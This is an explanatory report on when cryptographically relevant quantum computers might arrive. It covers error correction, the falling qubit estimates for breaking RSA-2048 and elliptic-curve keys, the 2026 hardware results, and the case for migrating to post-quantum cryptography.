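# When practical quantum computers will arrive, and how early to prepare for them

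## What counts as a practical quantum computer, and why does its date matter?

A quantum computer stores and processes information in the quantum states of isolated physical systems, such as single atoms, particles of light or superconducting circuits. It would offer no advantage for most everyday computing, but it would solve a few kinds of problem vastly faster than any ordinary computer. The encryption that protects most digital communication depends on two of those problems staying hard. Several companies already sell or rent quantum computers, but none of these machines is large or reliable enough to break encryption in actual use, and nobody knows when one will be. Some well-informed people say around 2029 and others say decades, partly because they have different machines in mind.

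### Qubits, noise and error correction

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a weighted combination of the two, and a set of *n* qubits has a separate weight for each of the 2^*n* possible strings of 0s and 1s. Measuring the qubits yields just one string, at random, with odds that depend on the weights. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel, as waves do, while those of right answers add up. Without this step, the measurement would return a random guess, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer at once and pick the best, as is often claimed. Researchers know how to arrange the cancellation for some problems with a suitable structure, but not for most problems.

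Qubits are also fragile. Stray heat, radiation and slightly mistimed control pulses disturb them. The step most prone to error is usually the two-qubit operation, in which the state of one qubit affects another, so engineers measure the length of a computation in two-qubit operations. *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, a conference talk by the Caltech physicist John Preskill (2025), put the accuracy of such an operation at 99.92% on Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios machine and 99.88% on Google's 105-qubit Willow chip. At roughly one error per thousand operations, a run of 1,000 operations has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and a run of 10,000 has about one chance in 22,000. Repeating the run and statistically correcting the results allows somewhat longer computations, but doesn't help with a run of a billion operations.

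Error correction gets past this by detecting and repairing errors during the computation. It encodes one reliable "logical" qubit in many "physical" qubits, which are individual error-prone devices, and this distinction matters throughout the forecasting debate. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes the best-known scheme, the surface code, in which physical qubits sit in a rectangular grid and interact with their nearest neighbours. The grid stores one logical qubit's information redundantly, so regular checks can locate a fault in one device without reading, and so destroying, the data. The surface code typically needs a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits for each logical one. Newer codes that link distant qubits typically need about ten, and sometimes as few as two.

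Error correction helps only if the hardware's error rate is below a certain threshold, because above it the extra devices introduce more faults than they repair. Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or proved in 1996 that below the threshold, a computation can run for as long as it needs to, with overhead that grows only slowly with its length. This is called fault tolerance, and it is harder to achieve than keeping a stored qubit intact, because the calculation and the repairs both run on faulty parts.

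Preskill compares today's quantum computers with practical ones by the number of operations they can perform. Today's noisy machines can perform thousands of two-qubit operations, which makes them increasingly useful to scientists but of limited use to businesses. Machines with a wide range of applications will need to perform billions or trillions, at least a million times as many. The number of qubits on a new chip, which headlines often report, is therefore a poor guide to progress.

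### What a large machine would break

Public-key cryptography lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret over an open line, and lets anyone check a digital signature. Each system relies on a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. In RSA, the older of the two main families, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. RSA-2048, the usual benchmark in forecasts, uses a product 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography starts from a point on a curve and applies a fixed rule a secret number of times to reach a second point. An attacker sees both points and has to find the secret number, called a discrete logarithm. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, commonly 256 bits.

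In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems efficiently. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and record the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again, a cycle of length four. The remainder halfway round the cycle is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic at the end, and an unlucky starting number means trying another. For a 617-digit number the cycle is extremely long, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find its length in a reasonable time. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the exponents at once and then make the weights interfere, so that a measurement reveals the length of the cycle. The number of steps grows only as a modest power of the number of digits. The same method recovers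 the secret number in an elliptic-curve system, and because those keys are shorter, a smaller quantum computer would be enough.

Symmetric ciphers such as AES, in which both sides already hold the same key, have no such cycle to find. The best general quantum attack on them is a search method called Grover's algorithm, which cuts the number of guesses to its square root. Breaking a 128-bit key would then take about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, but most of those 2^64 steps would have to run one after another on slow error-corrected hardware. A 256-bit key would still take about 2^128 steps, which is infeasible, so anyone worried about the attack can use a longer key. In *Sorting out the confusion on quantum computing utility* (Opinions Libres, 2025), Olivier Ezratty, an engineer who writes widely read surveys of the field, dismisses a speed-up of this size as insufficient in practice. However,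 the two ends of an internet connection usually agree on their AES key using public-key cryptography, so an attacker who breaks that step can read the traffic without attacking AES at all.

The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which means encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers but rest on different mathematical problems, which no known algorithm, including Shor's, solves efficiently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked cryptographers for candidates in 2016 and, as Physics World recounts, published three standards in 2024. Nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard for either kind of computer, though nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers either. The remaining work is to install the new cryptography everywhere that RSA and elliptic curves are now used, from web browsers to bank cards. The time an organisation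 needs for this is its migration time.

Anyone who can tap a line can record encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it once a capable quantum computer exists, a strategy known as harvest now, decrypt later. The risk to the victim depends on the data's shelf life, meaning how long it must stay secret. A diplomatic cable or a genome may still be sensitive in a few years, when a card payment may be worthless to a thief. Caballar (2026), in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*, quotes the physicist Shohini Ghose as saying that the day of the quantum break "is, in a sense, in the past". That is true of secrets with a long shelf life that an eavesdropper is already recording, but not of signatures, since a forger needs the working machine while people still rely on the signature.

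### Five events that people call "arrival"

"Q-Day", the popular name for the day quantum computers can break encryption, suggests a single moment. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has spent two decades correcting exaggerated claims about the field. In *Before we start on quantum* (2026), he lists "When is Q-Day?" among the questions with confused premises that non-experts ask him. His complaint applies to forecasts more generally, because people use "arrival" for at least five different events.

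One of these milestones has already happened, a computation beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers, whether or not the answer is useful. In July 2026 IBM (2026) reported such a run with the University of Chicago. It put 70 logical qubits through 2,415 logical two-qubit operations in about 15 minutes, with effective error rates ten times lower than those of the physical hardware. The task was to draw samples from a pattern too complex for the leading classical methods to reproduce in any feasible time. The samples have no practical use, but the run was meant to show that the machine could produce them and that the team could check how faithfully it had done so. Claims to have reached this milestone can later be overturned. Opinions Libres notes that after earlier claims by IBM and the Canadian firm D-Wave, other researchers published papers in which they argued that ordinary computers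 could do the same work.

A scientifically useful machine is harder to define. Physicists already learn things from today's noisy hardware, so by a loose standard this has arrived too. The US Department of Energy has set a stricter standard. In September it launched a $215 million initiative for "scientifically relevant" computers with at least 100 logical qubits and the capacity for hundreds of millions of fault-tolerant operations (Bracken 2026, *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race*). Darío Gil, the undersecretary in charge, said that around 100 logical qubits was possible as early as 2028. The qubit target looks close to the 70 in IBM's run, but the operations target is roughly a hundred thousand times the number in that run.

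A practical quantum computer can also mean a commercially useful one, though Opinions Libres sensibly points out that this depends on the user. A drug company that wants to simulate large molecules needs thousands of logical qubits, which Ezratty estimated in March 2025 were more than ten years away. A haulier may never benefit, because nobody has found a quantum method that clearly beats ordinary ones at planning routes. The machine also has to be worth its price, which he guesses at anything from $10 million to several billion, and beat ordinary computers, which keep improving. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of biological molecules, already does work that people once expected quantum computers to do.

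The fourth event is a fault-tolerant run of Shor's algorithm on a tiny number. Experimenters factored 15 with unprotected qubits in 2001, but this milestone requires logical qubits and fault-tolerant operations from start to finish. It looks near. *Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms* (Perlin, He and colleagues, 2026) reports running two other small algorithms, built entirely from fault-tolerant components, on Quantinuum's machines. Factoring 15 has no practical value, but doing it this way would be a sign that all the parts work together. Aaronson expects larger numbers to follow after that, though he does not claim to know how quickly.

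The last kind is the cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC, which can break the public-key cryptography in actual use within a practical time. Researchers gauge how big it must be with a resource estimate, a calculation of how many qubits, operations and hours an attack needs under stated assumptions about the hardware. For example, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 23,000 qubits and just over three days, using a type of superconducting qubit that nobody has yet assembled in anything like that number. What counts as a practical time depends on the attack. Three days is fast enough to read a stolen archive but far too slow to hijack a Bitcoin payment, which the network confirms in about ten minutes.

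These events need not happen in the order given here. A CRQC could easily come first, because code-breaking needs one known algorithm to run on one well-defined problem that ordinary computers have no good way to solve. Commercial quantum chemistry has to cost less than methods on ordinary computers, which keep improving.

### Who is dating what

In January 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told analysts that practical quantum computing was plausibly twenty years away, and shares in several quantum companies fell by 40% or more. At about the same time, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was speaking of useful machines within years, and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency had just updated its assessment. As Opinions Libres points out, the German agency was asking when a machine could break RSA-2048, while Huang was talking about a vague notion of usefulness. A quantum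 computer could break a bank's encryption in the early 2030s even if Huang is right that commercial use won't come until 2045.

A remark by Aaronson shows how quickly a prediction about one milestone can be taken as a prediction about another. In November 2025, he wrote in *Quantum computing* that it was "a live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, in November 2028. By the end of that month, financial news sites were quoting this in stories about the threat to Bitcoin. But when a reader asked whether he meant breaking encryption or a small demonstration, Aaronson replied that factoring 15 would count. In a follow-up post, he said it was overconfident to be nearly certain either that 2048-bit encryption would be broken within three to five years or that today's encryption would be safe for the next five.

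By the following spring he was passing on a much stronger claim. PostQuantum's *Scott Aaronson Sounds the Alarm* (2026) quotes his post of late April, in which he reports that hardware specialists he trusts now think a machine able to break deployed cryptosystems "ought to be possible by around 2029". A reader who compared only the dates, 2028 in November and 2029 in April, might conclude that the forecast had slipped by a year. In fact it had leapt forward, from factoring 15 to factoring a number of 617 digits. (And "ought to be possible" is still weaker than "will exist", since somebody has to pay for the machine and build it.)

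Some disagreement remains even after the statements are sorted by event. In March 2025 Ezratty judged a code-breaking machine to be far off, and a year later Aaronson's contacts put one about three years away. Estimates of the size required fell sharply in between, which explains some of the difference, but forecasters also disagree about how fast engineers can scale the hardware.

For most uses of quantum computing, a wrong date does little harm. Chemists, for example, can keep using their current methods until a useful quantum computer works, then buy time on it. Encryption is different because defenders have to finish migrating to new encryption before a machine that can break the current kind exists, and migration takes years. They may also get no warning. In December 2025 Aaronson wrote that the people who estimate what an attack requires will at some point stop publishing, to avoid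 helping adversaries, and that for all anyone knows they already have. A late migration also can't protect data that an eavesdropper has already copied. Defenders therefore have to compare the time until such a machine arrives with the time migration takes plus the time the data must stay secret, a comparison known as Mosca's inequality. If a clinic sends a medical record under RSA in December 2026 and someone records the transmission, the record will stay private for the thirty years it must only if no such machine exists before the end of 2056.

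## How large must a code-breaking machine be, and why does the answer keep shrinking?

Forecasting when a code-breaking machine will exist requires an estimate of how large it must be. Published estimates for breaking RSA-2048 fell from about a billion physical qubits in the early 2010s to under a million in 2025, and some designs from 2026 need fewer than 100,000. The fall to a million came from better mathematics and error correction. Most of the fall since then comes from assuming different hardware, which needs fewer qubits but is harder to build or much slower.

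### From an algorithm to a number of qubits

Most later estimates start from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, by the Google researcher Craig Gidney (2025). Gidney assumes a superconducting chip whose qubits form a square grid and interact only with their nearest neighbours. He also assumes that one operation in a thousand goes wrong, a slightly lower error rate than that of two-qubit operations on Google's Willow chip, that a round of error checks takes one microsecond, and that the control electronics need 10 microseconds to read a measurement and react to it.

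Gidney starts with the algorithm and ignores errors. His circuit uses about 1,400 logical qubits, of which 1,280 hold the exponents that Shor's algorithm combines and the rest do arithmetic. He then counts Toffoli gates, operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1. The arithmetic needs many of these, and they account for most of the resources required because the surface code can't perform them directly. Each one uses up a "magic state", which part of the machine has to prepare. The whole attack takes 6.5 billion Toffoli gates over about nine runs. Each run gives only partial information about the factors, and an ordinary computer combines the results.

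The error budget limits how often logical qubits can fail during a run. A run lasts about 12 hours and uses up to 1,600 logical qubits, including workspace. At a million rounds of error checks per second, that gives about 7 × 10^13 opportunities for a logical qubit to fail. If the probability of failure is 10^-15 each time, about 93% of runs finish without a logical failure.

That target determines the code distance, which is the smallest number of physical faults that can corrupt a logical qubit undetected. In the surface code, the failure rate falls exponentially as the distance increases, while the number of physical qubits grows only with the square of the distance. With one error per thousand operations, Gidney's design needs a distance of 25, which requires 2 × 26², or 1,352, physical qubits for each logical one.

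At that ratio of physical to logical qubits, the machine would need about two million physical qubits. But most of the logical qubits are idle most of the time, so Gidney stores the 1,280 that hold the exponents in a denser form that uses 430 physical qubits each, or about 550,000 for all of them. The 131 in active use take another 177,000, and the workspace and magic-state factories take 170,000. The total is 897,864, which he rounds up to a million in case the dense storage works slightly less well than he expects.

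The clock speed then gives the running time. Six factories together produce one magic state every 25 microseconds. Adding two 33-bit numbers uses 32 magic states, and clearing away the temporary results takes just as long, so Gidney allows two milliseconds for an addition. Summing all the steps gives the 12 hours per run. About nine runs, with an allowance for failures, take 4.96 days, which he rounds up to a week.

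The arithmetic in this calculation is more certain than the physical design. Researchers can test the arithmetic without a quantum computer because, as *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) notes, an ordinary computer can run a circuit of Toffoli gates on ordinary inputs. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs for attacks on RSA-2048 and a common elliptic curve, including the resources they use. The physical design is for a machine that nobody has built. Gidney's layout, for example, is a single continuous grid. *Taming Spacetime Overhead and Design Complexity in Distributed Fault-Tolerant Superconducting Quantum Computation* (2026) adapts it to several linked chips, allowing for extra errors and delays at the links and adding qubits to manage them.

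### A billion to a million

Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, report that the 2010 estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was about a billion physical qubits. By 2019 the estimate had fallen to 20 million, with a running time of eight hours. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, made the same hardware assumptions as Gidney did six years later, and their product of qubits and running time was about a hundredth of that in comparable earlier work. The savings came mainly from more efficient arithmetic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, credit better adding circuits, a version of Shor's algorithm with a shorter exponent, and table lookups. With a lookup, an ordinary computer calculates many possible products in advance,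 and the quantum computer fetches the one it needs instead of multiplying step by step.

The 2019 design still used about 6,200 logical qubits, three for each bit of the key. Researchers widely assumed that any design would need at least one per bit, because the calculation has to store numbers as long as the key. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to use fewer, by replacing each long number with its remainders on division by many small primes.

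Suppose an attack on the number 35 has to multiply 9 by 11. The product, 99, leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by the prime 13 and a remainder of 14 when divided by the prime 17. No other number below 221 (13 × 17) leaves both remainders. The machine can therefore compute one remainder, add its contribution to a running total, erase it and move on to the next prime, without storing the product. For RSA-2048, Gidney's version goes through roughly 20,000 primes of 21 bits each. It also keeps only the leading 33 bits of the running total, because Shor's algorithm can still find the length of the cycle when the pattern repeats only approximately.

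The original method was very slow because it needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, nearly a thousand times as many as the 2019 design, to use a sixth as many logical qubits. Gidney cut the gates to 6.5 billion by reorganising the arithmetic. He also used two advances in error correction. One is the dense storage, which adds a second layer of checks across groups of idle qubits. The other is a more efficient way of preparing magic states, which shrank each factory from 15 by 8 patches of the chip to 4 by 3.

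Even so, much of the drop from 20 million qubits to under a million came from allowing the machine to run longer. The 2019 machine would run for eight hours and the 2025 machine for five days. Multiplying qubits by days gives 6.7 million qubit-days for the first and 4.5 million for the second, a reduction of only a third. The longer run is still worthwhile for an attacker who can wait a week, because a machine with a million qubits is much easier to build than one with 20 million.

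Researchers are still improving the arithmetic, now with help from AI. In November 2026 Li and colleagues used a search guided by a language model to bring the attack below a billion Toffoli gates, though it needs about 2,500 logical qubits. In the same month Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, noticed that the attack reads the tables for thousands of primes at the same address, so one lookup can serve several primes. On Gidney's hardware model, their version takes 2.7 days with 997,000 physical qubits, or 16 hours with 3.2 million. The improvement at the smaller size is modest, because Gidney's own design takes 3.1 days under Sharma and Lau's timing assumptions.

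### Below 100,000

The first estimate under 100,000 physical qubits came in February 2026 from Iceberg Quantum, a company in Sydney. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) keeps Gidney's error rate and clock speed and adapts his algorithm, but replaces the surface code with one that links distant qubits, so that a single block protects many logical qubits. A block of 1,020 physical qubits stores 16 logical ones, or about 64 per logical qubit, compared with 430 in Gidney's densest storage. Breaking RSA-2048 would then take 94,000 physical qubits and about a month.

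Pinnacle's drawback is its longer links. On Gidney's chip each qubit connects to four neighbours. In the Google paper *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, including Gidney, object that Pinnacle needs up to ten connections per qubit, in a pattern that doesn't fit on a flat surface. They think such a chip could be harder to make, at a low enough error rate, than a larger one with simple wiring. Google has an interest in defending its own surface-code machine, but the objection is reasonable. Webster and colleagues also leave another hard problem to future work. An ordinary computer has to work out from the checks which errors have occurred, fast enough to keep up with the quantum computer. The method they used to test their code finds the most likely errors but is too slow for this. In September, *The Pinnacle Architecture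 with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (2026) gave a version with simpler wiring, and the qubit count rose to 120,820.

Neutral atoms avoid the wiring problem because lasers hold them in place and can bring any two of them together. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Caltech and its spin-off Oratomic, uses this mobility to run a code that stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms, plus more atoms for the checks. But moving and reading atoms is slow. Cain and colleagues assume a millisecond for each round of checks, a thousand times longer than on Gidney's chip, and a recent experiment that did not aim for speed took several milliseconds. About 13,000 atoms would be enough to attack RSA-2048, but Sharma and Lau calculate that the attack would take about 25 years. A machine with 102,000 atoms could do many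 gates at once and finish in 97 days, though Cain and colleagues call this estimate preliminary. Xue and Covey chose half a million atoms, in linked modules, partly because they expect the densest codes to add long delays.

The cat-qubit design from October instead assumes that one kind of error is extremely rare. An ordinary qubit suffers from bit flips, which turn 0 into 1, and phase flips, which disturb the way its weights interfere. A cat qubit suppresses bit flips so strongly that the code only has to correct phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits. Londe's figure of about 23,000 qubits is for qubits that each go about 100 years without a bit flip. No experiment has come close to that. If each qubit goes only about an hour without one, the machine needs an extra layer of protection and about 45,000 qubits.

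The table compares the RSA-2048 estimates. The fifth column multiplies physical qubits by running time, because a design can need fewer qubits if it runs for longer.

| Date | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Early surface-code designs | about 1 billion | – | – | – |
| May 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 | Better arithmetic |
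| May 2025 | Gidney | 0.9 million | 5 days | 4.5 | Arithmetic on small remainders; denser storage; smaller factories |
| Feb 2026 | Webster and colleagues | 94,000 | 1 month | 2.8 | Denser code that needs long-range links |
| Mar 2026 | Cain and colleagues, small version | 13,000 | about 25 years | 120 | Still denser code; movable but slow atoms |
| Mar 2026 | Cain and colleagues, fast version | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 | The same, with many gates at once |
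| Oct 2026 | Londe | 23,000 | 3.1 days | 0.07 | Qubits with almost no bit flips |
| Nov 2026 | Sharma and Lau | 997,000 | 2.7 days | 2.7 | Better arithmetic on Gidney's hardware |

The smallest machine in the table needs the most qubit-days, about 18 times as many as the 20-million-qubit machine of 2019. Clock speed accounts for much of this. In Webster and colleagues' design, 94,000 qubits can factor RSA-2048 in a month if a round of checks takes a microsecond. If a round takes a millisecond, finishing in a month requires 9.5 million qubits. The cat-qubit design needs by far the fewest qubit-days, but only if the hardware works as specified. A qubit that goes a century without a bit flip may be much harder to make than forty ordinary ones.

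### Elliptic curves are an easier target

Breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes nearly as many logical qubits as breaking RSA-2048, but far fewer steps. Babbush and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that breaking the curve used by Bitcoin would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The keys are an eighth as long as RSA-2048's, but the best attacks use about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key, compared with about 0.7 for RSA. Sharma and Lau's attack on RSA-2048 also uses 1,450 logical qubits but takes about 3 billion gates, roughly 40 times as many as the elliptic-curve attack. A shorter computation has fewer chances to fail, so each logical qubit needs less protection, and Babbush and colleagues estimate that their attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on hardware like Gidney's. The best earlier design with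 a low gate count needed about 9 million.

Such a machine would break a key in 18 minutes if the attack needs 70 million gates, and in 23 minutes if it needs 90 million. The team allows 15 microseconds per gate, adding 5 to the 10 that the control electronics take to react. An attacker can do half of the work before seeing the victim's key, because that half depends only on the curve. The rest then takes 9 to 12 minutes, close to the average time the Bitcoin network takes to confirm a payment.

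Cain and colleagues applied their neutral-atom design to the same circuits. In their main version, which has 11,961 atoms, each Toffoli gate takes about a quarter of a second, so 90 million gates take 264 days. This machine has about a fortieth as many qubits as Google's and takes about 17,000 times as long. The smallest version, with 9,739 atoms, would take about two and a half years by the same formula. With 26,000 atoms the time might fall to 10 days ("just a few days" in the abstract), although that again depends on their preliminary scheme for doing many gates at once. A machine that takes nine months per key could still be used to steal from a Bitcoin wallet whose public key has been visible for years, but it would be too slow to intercept a payment. A spy with a large archive of recorded traffic would have to choose carefully which keys to attack.

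Cat qubits would be much faster. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 126,133 cat qubits and nine hours, while Londe's estimate is just under 30,000 cat qubits and one hour. Oddly, Londe's design needs more qubits for this task than for RSA-2048, because the team designed the layout for RSA and reused its parts. The elliptic-curve figure is therefore a rough upper limit.

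Google's team did not publish its circuits, for fear of helping attackers. Instead, it released a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a claim is true without revealing why. The proof shows that the team has a circuit of the stated size that performs the central step correctly on 9,000 random test inputs. Other researchers have kept publishing. In April, *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) described a circuit with 1,333 logical qubits, down from 2,124 in an earlier design of the same type. In November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited a design by Initio Intelligence with 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates on 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits. Its gate count is less than half of Google's, so keeping the circuits secret doesn't seem to have held the field back for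 long.

### Can the decline continue?

The headline qubit counts can't keep falling at the same rate. They fell from a billion to about 10,000 in roughly fifteen years, a factor of 100,000, and another drop of that size would leave less than one qubit. The real limit is much higher because the most compact known attacks on RSA need slightly more than half a logical qubit per bit of key, or over 1,000 for RSA-2048, and each logical qubit needs at least one physical qubit. Cain and colleagues think denser codes could halve their own counts, but they expect that going much further would require a more compact algorithm and more accurate hardware.

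With the hardware Gidney assumes, the number of qubits may already be close to its minimum. In 2025 he wrote that he saw no way to cut it another tenfold without changing his physical assumptions. Storing the exponents alone takes more than half a million qubits. So far he has been right. Sharma and Lau's best design for a small machine, published eighteen months later, still needs just under a million. Their most compact circuit saves only about a tenth of the logical qubits and takes a week to run. But Gidney himself quotes the cryptographers' saying that "attacks always get better", and experts have been wrong about such limits before. Until 2024 most of them thought that factoring needed at least one logical qubit per bit of key.

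Attacks on elliptic curves probably have more room for improvement. Babbush and colleagues note that researchers have studied them less than factoring. Cain and colleagues think that better algorithms and error correction could make their fastest attacks more than ten times faster, and that faster ways of moving and reading atoms could eventually cut running times to hours or minutes.

Forecasters who extrapolate the decline therefore need to keep the hardware assumptions fixed. The hundredfold drop in ten months, from Gidney's million superconducting qubits to Oratomic's 10,000 atoms, compares different kinds of machine. The count for a flat superconducting chip has barely moved since May 2025. The 2026 designs matter because they give attackers more ways to succeed. A code-breaking machine could now use a million simple qubits, 100,000 qubits with long-range links, or a few tens of thousands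 of slow atoms or very stable cat qubits, and only one of these designs has to work.

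## How far has the hardware come, and could progress stall?

At the end of 2026, the leading quantum computers have between about 100 and 450 working qubits. Published designs for breaking RSA-2048 need from about 13,000 to nearly a million qubits, so machines have to grow at least thirtyfold and perhaps ten-thousandfold. This growth is useful only if error correction keeps working. Since 2024, experiments on two kinds of hardware have shown errors falling as error-correcting codes get larger, but only at small sizes, and a few scientists still expect error correction to fail at larger ones.

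### The machines of 2026

Superconducting chips are the fastest. A round of error checks on Google's Willow takes about a microsecond. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew a million samples from a random 78-qubit circuit in 22 seconds on IBM's 120-qubit Nighthawk chip. They estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would need more than a thousand years for the same job, although noise left only a faint trace of the intended pattern in the samples. Superconducting chips also have drawbacks. Their qubits are manufactured circuits that differ slightly from one another, and each usually interacts only with its neighbours.

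Quantinuum's Helios uses charged atoms, or ions, which electric fields hold in place and move. Any ion can interact with any other, and two-qubit operations fail less often than on its main rivals. But moving ions takes time, and a round of error checks lasts several milliseconds, thousands of times longer than on Willow.

Neutral-atom machines have the most qubits. In December 2025 Preskill listed a 448-atom machine from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra, on which about 1 in 220 two-qubit operations failed. Laser arrays already hold thousands of atoms, but their builders still need to make operations more accurate and to replace atoms that escape during a computation.

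Photonic computers, which use particles of light, are harder to compare with the rest, and Preskill's comparison does not include them. Photons barely interact with each other, so a two-qubit operation succeeds only some of the time, and when a photon is lost, the information it carries is lost too. PsiQuantum, the best-known company in this area, is trying to build a large error-corrected machine without first building a series of smaller general-purpose ones.

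| Platform | Machine | Physical qubits | Two-qubit error rate, late 2025 | Time per round of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | Google Willow | 105 | 0.12% | about 1 microsecond |
| Superconducting | IBM Heron | 156 | 0.12% | – |
| Trapped ion | Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 0.08% | several milliseconds |
| Neutral atom | Harvard, MIT and QuEra | 448 | 0.46% | several milliseconds |
| Photonic | no comparable machine | – | – | – |

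Counts of logical qubits are even harder to compare, because many come from experiments that detect errors without correcting them. In September the company Infleqtion announced 30 logical qubits made from 80 atoms. Ivezic (2026) explains in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that the company's code can reveal that an error has happened. It can't show which atom is at fault, so researchers usually discard the run.

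IBM's July experiment with "70 logical qubits" also relied on discarding runs. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's team used a few extra qubits to check the 70 for faults and kept only the runs in which no check found one. In an earlier experiment with the same number of qubits and two-qubit operations, the team kept one run in a thousand. Code-breaking takes so many operations that almost no run would pass every check.

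IBM's claim to have outperformed ordinary computers hasn't held up well either. Other researchers soon calculated the exact probability of every sample from the July run. The experimenters then posted a harder circuit, and Qiu and colleagues sampled from it on eight graphics processors in 864 seconds, against 870 for the quantum chip. Their samples were also much closer to the ideal, with a fidelity of at least 0.908, while the quantum team could guarantee only 0.349. In December, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) still presented the July result as a trustworthy product of error correction and did not mention the challenge.

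### Willow, and the results since

Google's Willow experiment, announced in December 2024, corrected errors. The team stored a single logical qubit in surface codes of three sizes, with grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 data qubits. These codes have distances of 3, 5 and 7 and can correct any one, two or three errors, respectively. The largest needs 49 data qubits and another 48 to check them for errors. The team repeated the checks many times, then read out the logical qubit to see whether it had changed.

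Each increase in the size of the error-correcting code cut the error rate by about half, Slashdot reported. The logical qubit failed in about 0.3% of rounds at distance 5 and about 0.14% at distance 7. The distance-7 qubit also lasted more than twice as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. Willow's error rate was therefore below the threshold at which error correction starts to help. But the experiment only stored the logical qubit and did not compute with it.

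Halving the error at each step isn't enough for a code-breaking machine of reasonable size. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 can tolerate about one failure per 10^15 rounds for each logical qubit. Reaching that from an error rate of 0.14% per round takes about 40 more halvings, which means a code distance of 87 and about 15,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. Gidney's design needs only 1,352 because it assumes that every kind of operation, including measurement, fails just once in a thousand tries. The improvement per step is roughly the threshold error rate divided by the hardware's actual error rate. Making every component twice as reliable would therefore cut the error fourfold per step, and each logical qubit would need only about a quarter as many physical qubits.

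Quantinuum reported a much lower error rate in October 2026. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored a logical qubit on Helios using a related code, the colour code, at distances 3, 5 and 7, which took 13, 37 and 73 ions. The error rate per round fell from 550 in a million to 38 in a million and then to 5 in a million, about twelvefold per step. The last figure rests on 3 failures in 29,000 trials of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 in a million, but that is still far below Willow's. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, whom Rojas quotes, called the result a significant milestone and said a scaled-up version could be reliable enough for useful computation with "less than a million physical qubits".

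If the twelvefold improvement continued, nine more steps would reach one failure in 10^15 rounds, at distance 25 and with 937 ions per logical qubit. That is a long extrapolation from three data points. Speed would also remain a problem, and Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, calls it the current constraint. A computation that takes 12 hours on Gidney's hypothetical chip would take years if each round lasted several milliseconds. An ion machine can apply many operations to whole blocks of qubits at once, while a superconducting chip needs about as many rounds as the code distance for each one. Even if this cut the running time by a factor of the code distance, each run would still take months.

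Researchers have also begun some of the steps from storage to computation. Lavasani and colleagues ran random two-qubit operations on pairs of logical qubits, and at distance 5 about one in 14,000 failed. Distance 7 would have needed more ions than Helios has. The operations in this test belong to a limited family that an ordinary computer can simulate easily, and a full computation also needs magic states. In October Google reported making magic states on Willow with an error of about one in 10,000. Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* records that Google kept about 8% of its attempts. That rate is acceptable because the chip can prepare the states in advance and retry after a failure.

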